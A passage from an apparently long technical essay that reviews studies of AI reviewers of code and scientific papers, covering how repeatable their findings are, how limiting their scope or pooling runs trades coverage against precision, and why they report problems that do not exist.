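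The findings also have to be true. Mahmud examined the explanations behind 1,309 correct rejections of buggy Verilog designs and found that 94% named the real defect. But Llama 3.3 rejected 74% of the buggy designs and correctly explained the defect in only 41%. A program that applies a rule to false findings will reject sound work, even if the rule is carefully written.

Under a fixed rule, the same findings always produce the same verdict, but the reviewer may report different findings from run to run. If a rejection depends on one finding that appears in 60% of runs, two runs will return different verdicts 48% of the time.

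## How a reviewer's scope affects what it finds and misses

When a program derives a verdict from a reviewer's findings, the verdict can only be as repeatable as the findings. An operator can try to make the findings more repeatable by limiting what the reviewer reads, what kinds of problem it looks for, or how much it reports, for example by asking for at most three findings or only serious ones.

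Each limit on a reviewer's scope can keep real problems out of its report. The reviewer cannot see flaws outside the material it is given, may not look for kinds of flaws that aren't listed, and may notice a minor flaw but not report it.

### Findings that come and go

The ten identical scans of Pillow in *The History Is the Detector* reported 243 different findings in total. Only 56 appeared in all ten runs, and 55 appeared in just one. The average run reported 134 findings, so the 56 that appeared every time made up about 42% of a typical list.

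These scans already had a narrow scope. A program used rules drawn from past vulnerabilities to choose the 8,115 places to check. The model (GPT-5 mini) only had to decide whether each place broke a given rule, and for 93% of the places it gave the same answer in all ten runs. The lists of flagged places still varied a lot between runs because nearly all the places were harmless, so the few doubtful ones made up much of each list.

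The researchers also ran OpenAI's Codex security scanner, which does not use these rules, ten times on the same code. Its findings overlapped substantially less between runs. The two tools report findings at different stages, so this is only weak evidence that an open search is less repeatable than a narrow one.

Ordinary code review looks unstable too. For *SWR-Bench*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 proposed changes to popular Python projects. Half contained issues that human reviewers had asked the programmer to fix, about 950 issues in all. One model reviewed the changes five times and found only 27 of these issues in every run. Several different models had only 36 in common. Most models in the study found between 14% and 28% of the known issues in one run, or roughly 130 to 260, so the 27 were probably a small part of what the model found each time.

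Reviewers that report more also tend to repeat themselves less. The models in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* differed greatly in how many findings they added to those of the company's own scanner:

| Claude model and effort setting | Share of the scanner's findings reported | Extra findings over five runs | Extra findings seen only once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, medium | 68% | 5 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, high | 68% | 6 | 17% |
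| Opus 4.7, max | 71% | 36 | 47% |
| Sonnet 4.6, high | 81% | 54 | 46% |
| Sonnet 4.6, medium | 81% | 60 | 62% |

In Snyk's test, 85% of the findings that matched the scanner's appeared in all five runs, compared with 14% of the extra findings. This probably overstates the difference in repeatability, because Snyk used a looser rule for the first group. It counted two matching findings as the same if they named the same type of flaw, while two extra findings also had to name the same file and line. If a model placed one extra flaw on line 40 in one run and line 42 in the next, it would be counted as two findings that never recurred.

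A consistent list of findings can still omit the same flaws every time. On the largest test program, Opus 4.6 at high effort got the same score in all five runs and missed every known path traversal flaw each time. These flaws let an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder.

Variation between runs can change which review method looks best. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) tests whether a model is better at reviewing work in a fresh session than in the session that produced it. The fresh session ranked highest in the first of three runs but in neither of the others. An earlier version of the paper tested only the first run but stated that the ranking held in all three.

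### What pooling runs adds and costs

An operator can run a reviewer several times and combine the lists. If one run reports a problem with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* runs reports it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A problem that appears in 40% of runs has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in five. But the formula applies equally to false alarms. Suppose the shop's program has 20 real problems, each with a 50% chance of appearing in a run, and 200 harmless places, each with a 5% chance of being reported by mistake. The expected results are:

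| Findings the operator keeps | Real problems | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from a single run | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| All from five runs | 19.4 | 45.2 | 30% |
| Those in at least two of five runs | 16.3 | 4.5 | 78% |
| Those in at least three of five runs | 10 | 0.2 | 98% |

Keeping every finding nearly doubles coverage but lowers precision. Requiring a finding to appear twice improves both in this example because the false alarms are random, but real false alarms may not be. In one of Snyk's test programs, all 25 model runs wrongly reported an SQL injection in a function that prints a query but never sends it to a database, so no voting rule would have removed it.

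Pooling findings from several runs makes frequent findings more repeatable but rare ones less repeatable, so a pooled list is not always more repeatable than a list from a single run. For example, a harmless place with a 5% chance of appearing in one run has a 23% chance of appearing in a pool of five. Two single runs disagree about it 9.5% of the time, while two pools disagree 35% of the time.

Ten runs of the scanner on Pillow produced 243 findings. Three runs recovered 76% of them and five recovered 86%. The second run added 32 new findings, the third added 18 on average, and the fourth and fifth together added about 24. The researchers estimated that the scanner could report about 302 findings in total, so the ten runs had found about 80% of them. The estimate uses a method from ecology that calculates how many species a survey missed from the number seen only once or twice.

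Those are places the model called flawed, and some may be harmless. A better test is the 21 vulnerabilities that developers later disclosed and fixed in that version of Pillow. Only five reached the model. The ten runs together reported four of the five, while a typical run reported one. More runs could not have found the other 16, because the scanner that chose places for the model to review had passed over 14 and a filter had discarded two. The scanner had no rule for the kind of weakness in eight of the 14. Pooling runs can recover only what a reviewer misses by chance within its scope.

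Each run on Pillow cost about $161 with GPT-5 mini. One run with the stronger GPT-5.5 cost about $900 and reported a similar number of findings, so five runs with GPT-5 mini cost less than one with GPT-5.5. Ten runs with GPT-5 mini together included 97% to 99% of the findings that each of three other GPT models had reported.

Zeng and colleagues instead asked a language model to merge the reports and drop doubtful findings. With ten reports from Gemini 2.5 Flash, coverage rose from 14% to 30%, and precision stayed at about 17%. Five reports from this model gave slightly better results overall than one from the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 63% of the price. Beyond five, each extra report cost the same but improved the results less. Even after merging, a programmer would read about five comments that matched no known issue for each one that did.

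### Limiting what the reviewer reads

A reviewer that sees only the changed lines has less to explore, so its runs can differ in fewer ways. But it may miss a flaw that depends on other code, or report one that other code prevents. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run the code. When it saw only the changed lines, it still found many important problems but also raised many false alarms.

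Access to more code does not always help a reviewer. Zeng and colleagues compared a simple reviewer that read the changed lines with an agent that could explore the codebase. Using the agent raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision from 8% to 10% but lowered its coverage from 21% to 19%. It raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's coverage from 14% to 23% but lowered its precision from 10% to 8%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may make better use of the extra code.

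*OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang et al., 2026) describes a compromise built at Alibaba. Ordinary software selects the changed files that need review and gives each one written criteria based on its file type and the project's own rules. A separate copy of the model then reviews each file. It can read other files, up to 500 lines at a time, but can comment only on the file it was assigned. Finally, another call to the model removes any comment that the changed lines contradict.

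They compared this system with two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, on 200 real code changes for which engineers had verified 1,505 review comments. The table shows three of the six models they tested.

| Model | Reviewer | Comments made | Known problems found | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenCodeReview | 889 | 301 | 20.0% | 33.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 5,980 | 435 | 28.9% | 7.2% |
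| Claude Opus 4.8 | OpenCodeReview | 465 | 176 | 11.7% | 37.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 1,200 | 191 | 12.7% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenCodeReview | 728 | 234 | 15.5% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 266 | 74 | 4.9% | 27.8% |

OpenCodeReview found fewer of the known problems than Claude Code with each of the five models used to compare them, but its comments were much more likely to match a known problem. It beat Codex on both measures. It also used far fewer tokens than Claude Code, about one-fifteenth as many with Opus 4.6.

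The precision figures are probably too low, especially for Claude Code, because a valid comment counts as wrong if the answer key lacks it. The key comes from *AACR-Bench* (2026), which reports that three models agreed on only 11 of its comments, while a large share came from a single model. Another model would probably have added valid comments to the key.

It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the fixed scope, because OpenCodeReview also has its own search tools and a final filter, and Li and colleagues did not test the parts separately. They present fixed files and criteria as a remedy for unstable reviews, but they repeated only the scoring, not the reviews themselves, so they did not check whether the findings recurred. The Pillow scans suggest that some instability would remain, since their findings varied even though the places and rules were the same in every run.

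Fixed file selection can also make a reviewer miss the same problem in every run. By default, OpenCodeReview skips test data, generated code and files with extremely large changes. If a programmer left the database password in a test data file, an agent that chose its own files might open it in some runs, but OpenCodeReview would always skip it under its default settings.

### Naming the kinds of problem to look for

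The most detailed evidence on limiting the kinds of problem comes from scientific papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, took 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning and planted 357 errors in them. The errors were of four kinds:

- **Citations**, such as reversing the conclusion of a cited paper.
- **Numbers**, such as percentages that add up to 115%.
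- **Mathematics**, such as a flipped sign in an equation.
- **General issues**, from typos to an abstract that contradicts the results.

Each paper had three altered copies with up to four errors each, and one unaltered copy to test for false alarms. Three models and Claude Code reviewed every copy under three prompts. Claude Code used Claude Opus 4.7 and could run programs and fetch papers. The free-form prompt was one sentence asking for a referee's report. The short structured prompt, at 471 words, named the four kinds of error and gave a brief example of each. The long one, at 5,946 words, explained in detail how to check for them.

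The table gives the share of planted errors found and, after the slash, the share of reported problems on unaltered copies that were clearly false.

| Reviewer | Prompt | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Free-form | 36.7% / 1.0% | 43.9% / 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Short | 52.5% / 19.3% | 65.9% / 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Long | 53.3% / 5.2% | 72.2% / 11.5% |
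| GPT-5.5 | Free-form | 60.5% / 8.7% | 63.9% / 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Short | 68.9% / 17.1% | 76.1% / 21.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Long | 61.3% / 3.4% | 81.1% / 13.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Free-form | 11.9% / 7.0% | 11.1% / 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Short | 20.9% / 27.3% | 48.9% / 21.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Long | 37.3% / 5.6% | 51.1% / 22.7% |
| Claude Code | Free-form | 28.8% / 7.4% | 34.4% / 7.4% |
| Claude Code | Short | 53.1% / 16.7% | 66.7% / 12.0% |
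| Claude Code | Long | 61.0% / 3.5% | 73.3% / 6.8% |

A short prompt naming the four kinds of error produced most of the gain in coverage, but it also raised the share of false reports in every case. The long instructions lowered that share to between 3% and 6% on astrophysics papers, but on machine learning papers they lowered it only for GPT-5.5 and Claude Code. Mathematics was the main source of false reports. Across the leading systems, 30% of the mathematical errors reported in unaltered astrophysics papers were false, as were 67% of those reported in unaltered machine learning papers.

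The structured prompts also narrowed the differences between models in the share of errors they found. Under the free-form prompt, the best of the three models found 49 percentage points more of the astrophysics errors than the worst. The long prompt cut this gap to 24 points, and cut the gap on machine learning papers from 53 points to 30. But two reviewers that find the same number of errors may still find different ones. Among six reviewing set-ups, the correlation between the astrophysics errors detected by any two ranged from 0.2 to 0.54.

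Narrowing the search made reviewers miss more general issues, the broadest category. On astrophysics papers, the short prompt raised the share of mathematical errors that Gemini found from 2% to 41%, but the share of general issues it found fell from 27% to 11%. Claude Code's share of general issues fell from 44% to 33%. The long prompt reversed these losses, but on unaltered papers it roughly halved the number of general issues that reviewers reported. Only about 3% of such reports were false, so the reviewers had probably stopped reporting some real problems that were already in the papers.

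The benchmark does not measure what reviewers miss outside their scope. Its structured prompts list the same four kinds of error that the researchers planted, so it measures how much a scope helps when it matches the planted errors. A reviewer that overlooked a missing control group or an unoriginal idea would lose no points. Each reviewer also read each copy only once, so the results do not show whether a structured prompt makes the findings more repeatable.

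The figures for planted errors are more trustworthy than those for false reports. Three AI judges decided whether a review had detected each planted error, and their votes correlated at 0.90 or more. On one paper, a person agreed with them on 127 of 132 decisions. Correlations were much lower, between 0.32 and 0.58, among the judges who decided whether a general issue in an unaltered paper was real.

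A prompt can also affect which evidence a reviewer gathers. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Code ran no programs under the free-form prompt, but under the long prompt it wrote and ran 21 scripts to check calculations. It never fetched a cited paper, though it could. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, Skepthical, has to fetch cited papers. It found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other reviewer found more than 27%. Skepthical had no such advantage on machine learning papers, perhaps because the models had already learned that literature in training. Skepthical checks at most 13 claims per paper, and when it missed a citation error, it was usually because it had not selected that claim for checking.

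*The History Is the Detector* compared a security scanner that follows fixed rules with scanners that search openly. It tested them on an old version of the encryption library wolfSSL that is now known to contain 64 flaws. The rule-based scanner found 33 of them using GPT-5 mini. The Codex scanner found 22 with the stronger GPT-5.5, and a scanner from Anthropic found 15 with Claude Opus 4.8. The rule-based scanner may have found more flaws partly because it reported more findings, 103 compared with the Codex scanner's 52.

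The open scanners still found eight flaws that the rule-based scanner missed, even when it ran a second time with another model. All the scanners missed the same 21 flaws. In one, the library reused a number that has to be different for every encryption. Each rule describes a risky operation at one place in the code, so none could describe this flaw, where no single line is wrong. An operator who relies on a narrow reviewer can pair it with an open one, just as an open question on a checklist can catch problems that nobody listed.

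### Limiting how much the reviewer reports

OpenAI's formula for the value of a finding shows how strict a reporting limit should be. A suspicion is worth reporting when its value is above zero, which means that its probability of being right must exceed

$$p^* = \frac{K+F}{S+F}$$

With the earlier example's ten minutes for checking a report (*K*) and twenty minutes' worth of damage from a false alarm (*F*), the threshold depends on the cost saved by catching the bug (*S*):

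| Cost saved by catching the bug | Probability needed to report it |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 38% |
| 10 hours | 5% |

An instruction such as "report only what you are sure of" therefore suits minor flaws but is much too strict for dangerous ones. The reviewer of the order page should mention a possible SQL injection even if it is probably a false alarm, but should leave out a doubtful comment about style. Trębacz and colleagues note that even a correct comment can have negative value, such as one pointing out a typo in someone's personal notebook.

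The formula can also be used to judge Claude Code's long lists. With Opus 4.6, Claude Code found 134 more known problems than OpenCodeReview did but made 5,091 more comments, or 38 for each extra problem. Assuming the same time for checking and false alarms, the longer lists would be worthwhile only if missing one of these extra problems would lose the shop about 19 hours on average. The true threshold is lower if many of the unmatched comments were valid.

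OpenAI can adjust its reviewer's tradeoff between precision and coverage by changing the reviewer's instructions, which range from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to reporting as many as possible. Projects can also add their own guidelines. In deployment, programmers change their code after 53% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's cloud coding agent, and 46% of those comments lead to a change. These rates don't measure coverage, and they measure precision only roughly, since a programmer may act on a false alarm or ignore a real bug.

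The best setting also depends on who reads the findings. When OpenAI uses automated checks to train models that write code, it prefers to catch as many mistakes as possible and accepts more false alarms. No programmer has to read those reports, so *K* is close to zero and false alarms can't erode programmers' trust. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using the same reviewer for training and for reporting to programmers.

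Capping the number of findings can also make a reviewer miss errors. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used 713 altered copies of scientific papers, each with one planted error that undermined a main claim, and asked models to rank the passages most likely to contain it. GPT-5 had the error among its first three passages in 19% of the copies and among its first ten in 39%, so a cap of three instead of ten would have lost about half of the errors it found. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 16% and 20%, so the same cap would have lost a fifth. The right cap depends on how well the model ranks the passages it flags.

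Reviewers may also stop early without being told to. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, the best-performing review tool, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, reported an average of 1.3 findings per change. It found 38% of the known issues in changes that had one, but only 9% in changes that had five or more. Its precision did not fall on changes with more issues, so it seems to have reported too few issues rather than the wrong ones. The Snyk study similarly describes models that reported one example of a repeated flaw and left out the rest. A programmer who fixes everything on a short list should therefore have the new version reviewed again.

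### Dividing the search among human reviewers

Software engineers have studied the same choices among human reviewers. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (1995), Porter, Votta and Basili had 48 graduate students work in teams of three to find faults in documents that specify what a program must do. Some teams had no guidance, and others used the same checklist for every member. In the remaining teams, each member followed a procedure, called a scenario, for finding one class of fault.

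Students with a checklist found no more faults than those without guidance, but teams using scenarios found more than either. The scenarios helped students find the faults they targeted, and this narrower scope did not make the students worse at finding other faults. But some of the AI reviewers of scientific papers did miss more outside their scope when it was narrow.

The two methods may differ in that a checklist specifies what to look for, while a scenario also specifies how to look and gives each reviewer a different task. Three reviewers with the same checklist can easily find the same faults and miss the same ones.

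Later experiments gave mixed results. Porter and Votta repeated the study with professional developers in 1998 and again found that scenarios worked best. Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio repeated it in 1997 and found no advantage for scenarios.

In perspective-based reading, a related method, each reviewer reads as someone who will use the document, such as a tester who has to write test cases from it. In a 1996 experiment by Basili and colleagues, where there was a clear difference, professional developers at NASA did better with this method than with their usual one. The advantage was greater on generic documents than on NASA's own. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich reported in 2001 that pairs of developers at Bosch Telecom found more defects in code with perspective-based reading than with a checklist, and with less effort per defect.

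These results suggest that an operator running several AI reviews should consider giving each run a different task instead of repeating one task. For the order page, one run could trace everything a customer types, a second could look for leaked secrets, and a third could try unusual cases such as a customer with no orders.

There is little direct evidence that dividing a review into narrower checks works better for AI. Skepthical, which uses separate modules for citations, mathematics, numbers and general issues, found 71% of the planted errors in astrophysics papers. A single GPT-5.5 reviewer with a short prompt found 69%, a difference well within the margin of error. However, Skepthical's share of false reports was much lower (3% against 17%).

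Porter, Votta and Basili also tested having team members meet to combine their lists. The teams found some new faults in these meetings, but their final lists omitted about as many that one member had already found. AI reviewers don't need a meeting, since a program can keep every finding from every run. If a language model merges the lists instead, as in Zeng and colleagues' method, it can also discard a real problem that only one run reported.

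## Why AI reviewers report problems that do not exist

An operator who keeps every finding from every run also keeps the false ones. When a reviewer wrongly reports that the order page leaves a database connection open, the programmer has to search the code for a fault that isn't there. Some false reports come from the reviewer misreading the work, and others from how the operator words the request. Some reports that look false turn out to be true.

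### Borderline cases

In the clearest cases of hallucinated findings, the AI reviewer invents a fact. *HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a code change that only affects whether a program waits for a user's record to arrive. The AI reviewer warned of SQL injection, although the change contained no database query. At the software company Atlassian, annotators checked 143 AI review comments and found that 32 (22%) contained at least one claim that the changed code did not support.

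A reviewer can also describe the work correctly but fault it for breaking a rule that nobody set. For example, it might correctly note that customers can't sort their orders on the order page, then reject the page for that even though the shop never asked for sorting. These invented requirements are harder to spot because the reviewer's facts are correct. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI reviewer that criticized a particle physics paper for leaving out details that outsiders would need to repeat the analysis. An expert agreed that the details were missing, but replied that CERN keeps them internally and does not expect authors to publish them.

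If an AI reviewer gives a misspelled code comment as a reason not to merge, and the team never asked for spelling mistakes, the finding is hallucinated because the misspelling breaks no stated requirement. If the team did ask for them, the finding is real. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* counts trivial remarks like this together with invented bugs, while Kim and colleagues count them as correct but unimportant, so hallucination rates from different studies are hard to compare.

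A correct finding may also look false because the answer key is incomplete. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), an AI reviewer objected to 12 of 74 scientific results that Dong had prepared as error-free examples. On a closer reading, 8 of the objections were right. One result, for example, had a unit label that contradicted the program's documentation. Kim and colleagues found that 26% of AI criticisms of scientific papers matched nothing in the human reviews, yet experts judged 82% of these to be correct, compared with 84% of the other AI criticisms.

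### Wrongly rejecting correct code

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) measured how often AI reviewers reject correct programs. The study gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution, and asked whether the code met the requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. Another asked for a short explanation after the verdict. The longest asked any model that answered no to explain the problem and then correct the code.

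The table shows the share of correct programs that each model rejected on two sets of short Python tasks. The number before the slash is for HumanEval, and the number after it is for MBPP.

| Model | Verdict only | Verdict, then explanation | Verdict, then explanation and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% / 35.9% | 58.5% / 74.1% | 73.2% / 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% / 58.5% | 34.1% / 55.7% | 36.0% / 62.3% |
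| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% / 34.7% | 23.2% / 35.1% | 34.1% / 39.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% / 60.9% | 31.1% / 47.8% | 48.8% / 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% / 74.7% | 86.6% / 91.9% | 84.1% / 88.2% |

Every model rejected more correct programs under the longest prompt than when asked only for a verdict. Asking for an explanation alone sharply raised wrongful rejections by GPT-4o and Llama but lowered them for Mistral.

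The longest prompt made GPT-4o catch slightly more bugs but also reject many more correct programs. On MBPP, GPT-4o accepted only 19 buggy programs when it gave just a verdict, so a stricter prompt could catch at most 19 more. The longest prompt made it reject 267 more correct programs.

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. When Jin and Chen used the longest prompt again in a later experiment, Claude rejected 46% of the correct HumanEval programs, up from 36%, and Gemini rejected 25%, down from 34%. These models are also no longer current. In Mahmud's more recent tests, the best reviewers rejected fewer than 6% of correct chip designs.

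Jin and Chen sorted the explanations for 4,190 wrongful rejections by their main reason:

| Reason the model gave | Share |
|---|---|
| The logic is wrong, often with no example of an input that fails | 48.2% |
| The code breaks a requirement that the task does not contain | 14.1% |
| The code goes wrong at a boundary, such as using "<" instead of "≤" | 13.2% |
| The code breaks a requirement that the model misread | 11.7% |
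| All other reasons | 12.8% |

Complaints about speed or style were rare, so these models were mostly claiming that working code did not work.

### Whether asking for problems creates them

A model may treat a request for problems as a sign that there are some. Jin and Chen's results give this some support. Their prompts put the verdict first, so unless the models reasoned before answering, the request itself must have made them stricter. By contrast, Mahmud's reviewers usually rejected fewer correct designs when they wrote their reasons before the verdict. Asking for reasons seems to do more harm when the model must give its verdict before working through the code.

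Dong added one sentence to the request, telling the reviewer to find what the visible tests did not cover. The reviewer then raised false alarms on 21 percentage points more of the correct programs, but it also flagged 31 points more of the defective ones.

Sometimes the operator accidentally introduces the false requirement. In another of Dong's experiments, the reviewer checked programs that each carried out one step of a larger scientific problem. When the instructions presented the whole problem as the task, the reviewer flagged 69% of the correct programs in at least one of eight readings. Some of its objections were that the program did not solve the whole problem. When Dong rewrote the instructions to name the step, the share of correct programs flagged fell to 36%, but the share of defective programs flagged also fell, from 88% to 73%.

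Asking for more findings does not always make a larger share of them false. Kim and colleagues let a GPT-5.4 reviewer make up to 15 criticisms of each paper instead of 5. It made 7.4 on average, up from 3.6, and the share that an AI judge considered correct, significant and well supported stayed about the same (94% and 95%). A model that invented problems to fill a quota would probably have made more criticisms and got a larger share of them wrong. But these papers were early versions of long manuscripts, which nearly always have something to criticize. Asking for problems is probably most misleading when the work is sound, as with a correct ten-line program.

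### Catching more problems and inventing more

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports a tradeoff in CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code. OpenAI trained it using people's ratings of earlier critiques. Longer critiques were more likely to mention a given bug, but also more likely to include invented or trivial problems.

The researchers could choose a point on this tradeoff without retraining the model. For each program, CriticGPT generated 28 critiques, and software chose the one with the highest value of

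$$\text{predicted human rating} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticized}$$

Raising λ favoured longer critiques, which were more comprehensive but contained more false or trivial claims. The best balance for training other models was not known.

People who edited CriticGPT's critiques did better than this tradeoff would predict. They often deleted its comments, and the edited critiques had fewer invented or trivial problems than the originals but were about as comprehensive. People working alone invented the fewest problems but wrote much less comprehensive critiques.

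One AI reviewer can find more real problems than another while inventing fewer. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh et al., 2026) compared five AI systems that review machine learning papers. Reviewer2 had the highest coverage, finding 64% of critical flaws and 47% of minor ones, and about 3.6% of the flaws it reported were hallucinated. CycleReviewer found 22% of critical flaws and 18% of minor ones, and about 16.2% of the flaws it reported were hallucinated.

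These figures are rough. The answer key consists of valid flaws that the human and AI reviewers reported, so a system that reports many flaws also adds many to the key. A small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, decided which flaws were valid and agreed with human experts on only 78% of a sample. Phan and colleagues also found that every hallucinated flaw was minor, but this may not hold elsewhere, since AI reviewers of code have invented serious security flaws.

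Kim and colleagues instead had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from three AI reviewers and the journals' human reviewers.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Each paper's highest-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
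| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Each paper's lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important. However, when two experts rated the same criticism, they disagreed about its correctness 14% of the time, about as often as experts judged GPT-5.2's criticisms to be wrong.

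The experts also left 260 comments on the AI reviewers' weaknesses. The most common complaints were that the reviewer ignored the field's normal practice (54 comments) and that it made excessive or irrelevant demands (46). Another 37 were that it called something missing when the paper contained it. Unreasonable demands seem to have been a bigger problem in these reviews than invented facts.

### Why most flags can be wrong when flaws are rare

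Most of a reviewer's flags can be wrong, even if it seldom flags sound work, when few of the items it checks are flawed. Suppose 5% of 1,000 code changes are flawed, and a reviewer flags 90% of the flawed changes and 10% of the sound ones. It flags 45 of the 50 flawed changes and 95 of the 950 sound ones, so only 45 of its 140 flags, or 32%, are correct.

In general, if *f* is the share of changes that are flawed, *C* the share of flawed changes that the reviewer flags and *A* the share of sound changes that it flags, the share of flags that are right is

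$$\frac{fC}{fC + (1-f)A}$$

The same reviewer gives very different results on different sets of 1,000 changes:

| Flawed share | Flawed changes flagged | Sound changes flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

A reviewer tested on equal numbers of sound and flawed programs, as in Jin and Chen's experiment, looks much more precise than it is in ordinary use, where flaws are rarer. If 5% of programs were flawed and GPT-4o made errors at the same rates as on HumanEval, about 16% of its rejections would be correct when it gave only a verdict, and about 7% under the longest prompt. For 90% of its rejections to be correct at that 5% rate, a reviewer that catches 90% of flawed programs could reject only about 0.5% of sound ones.

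False reports can overwhelm the people who have to check them. The project behind curl, a data-transfer program, used to pay people for reporting security flaws. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026), the project closed the scheme after AI-generated reports pushed the share of reports that were confirmed below 5%.

### Letting the reviewer report nothing

Allowing a reviewer to report no problems is evidently not enough to stop it from reporting false ones. All of Jin and Chen's prompts let the model answer "yes", and the longest one asked for an explanation only after a "no", yet the models still rejected many correct programs. The experiment doesn't show whether telling the reviewer more explicitly that it may find no problems would help.

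A reviewer can also be allowed to report doubts without blocking the code. Dong's reviewers could do this by marking a finding as advisory. Over eight readings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised a finding of either kind on 59% of defective programs and 34% of correct ones, but it raised a blocking finding on only about 4% of defective programs and 3% of correct ones. The advisory label kept most of the false alarms out of its verdicts, but also nearly all of the real bugs. These bugs were hard to find because every program had already passed the visible tests.

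### Requiring quoted evidence

Kim and colleagues required the AI reviewers to support each criticism with quotations, but experts still judged 14% to 18% of the criticisms incorrect. One reviewer accurately quoted a sentence about calculating future air pollution in China, then claimed that the paper did not correct for a known bias in climate models. But the paper described the correction in another passage, with its own equation.

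Jin and Chen suggest requiring the reviewer to give more specific evidence by citing the exact requirement that the code breaks and an input for which it gives the wrong result. This would make it harder for the reviewer to add requirements or claim vaguely that the logic is wrong, which together account for 62% of the wrongful rejections. They did not test this as an instruction to the reviewer.

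### Adding a reviewer that only removes findings

A second reviewer can check each finding and remove those it can refute. In the base-rate example, suppose the second reviewer keeps 90% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones. About 40 true flags and 10 false ones remain, so 81% are right. But if it makes many of the same mistakes as the first reviewer and keeps 60% of the false flags, only 42% are right. In both cases, it also discards a tenth of the real flaws that the first reviewer found.

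*HalluJudge* filters review comments with a model that reads each comment and the changed code, then decides whether the code supports every claim in the comment. On the 143 comments from Atlassian, the best version had a precision and a coverage of 0.85. At those rates, it would remove about 27 of the 32 hallucinated comments and 5 of the 111 sound ones, lowering the hallucinated share from 22% to about 4%.

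The filter did much worse at predicting which comments programmers found useful. Programmers had rated 557 comments and liked 66% of them. They liked 67% to 72% of the comments that the filter would have kept, depending on the version, so filtering barely improved the share they liked. It would also have removed 35% to 47% of the comments they liked.

Programmers may like a false comment or dislike a true one, but the filter's definition may also be too strict. The filter checks comments against only the changed lines, so it can treat a true comment about another part of the program as unsupported. OpenCodeReview's filter removes only comments that the changed lines contradict, so it should keep more of these true comments.

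Filters can work well on narrower tasks. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that the best method was 93% to 94% accurate at telling real warnings from false ones in the output of conventional bug-finding software. Most of these warnings were about memory-handling errors and involved only short pieces of code. Agarwal points out that filtering a language model's findings is a different problem, because the model that checks a finding may share the biases of the one that produced it.

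Agarwal's own system searches for security flaws and then tries to disprove them. For each suspected flaw, one AI agent argues it is real and two others try to refute it. Those two see only the claim, so the first agent's reasoning can't influence them. A suspected flaw that survives goes to a larger group, then to a practical test and finally to a model from another company. In a month, across seven targets, the system discarded about 79% of roughly 171 suspected flaws. The surviving reports led to four officially registered vulnerabilities.

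The 79% does not measure accuracy, because some of the discarded flaws may have been real. In one case, the agents unanimously dismissed a flaw in the image library lcms2 because they thought an attacker would have to deliver a 174-megabyte file. Another agent, told to look for a smaller file, found that 4.8 kilobytes was enough, and the flaw became one of the four registered vulnerabilities. Agarwal ran the project alone and changed the procedure along the way, so the results do not show which stages helped.

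The agents could also agree on a flaw that did not exist. In an early search of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, they reported that an attacker could gradually decrypt a message by sending altered versions and watching how the program responded. Agarwal writes that more than 80 agents endorsed this finding, including ten whose job was to check it. All of them assumed that if an altered message had valid padding (the filler added before encryption), the program would recover the real key. But it would recover a wrong key and then fail a later check, so the attacker would see the same response as for invalid padding.

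### Running the code

One practical test disproved the reported OpenSSL flaw. A fresh agent compiled the library and ran three cases, and the two with wrong keys returned identical values. Agarwal then made practical tests a standard part of the procedure.

Jin and Chen tested a similar remedy on a larger scale. When a model rejected a program and supplied a correction, their software ran both versions through tests. It overturned the rejection if only the original passed, or if both passed and behaved alike, since the correction was then unnecessary. It upheld the rejection if only the corrected version passed. If both failed, the model judged the program again, up to twice.

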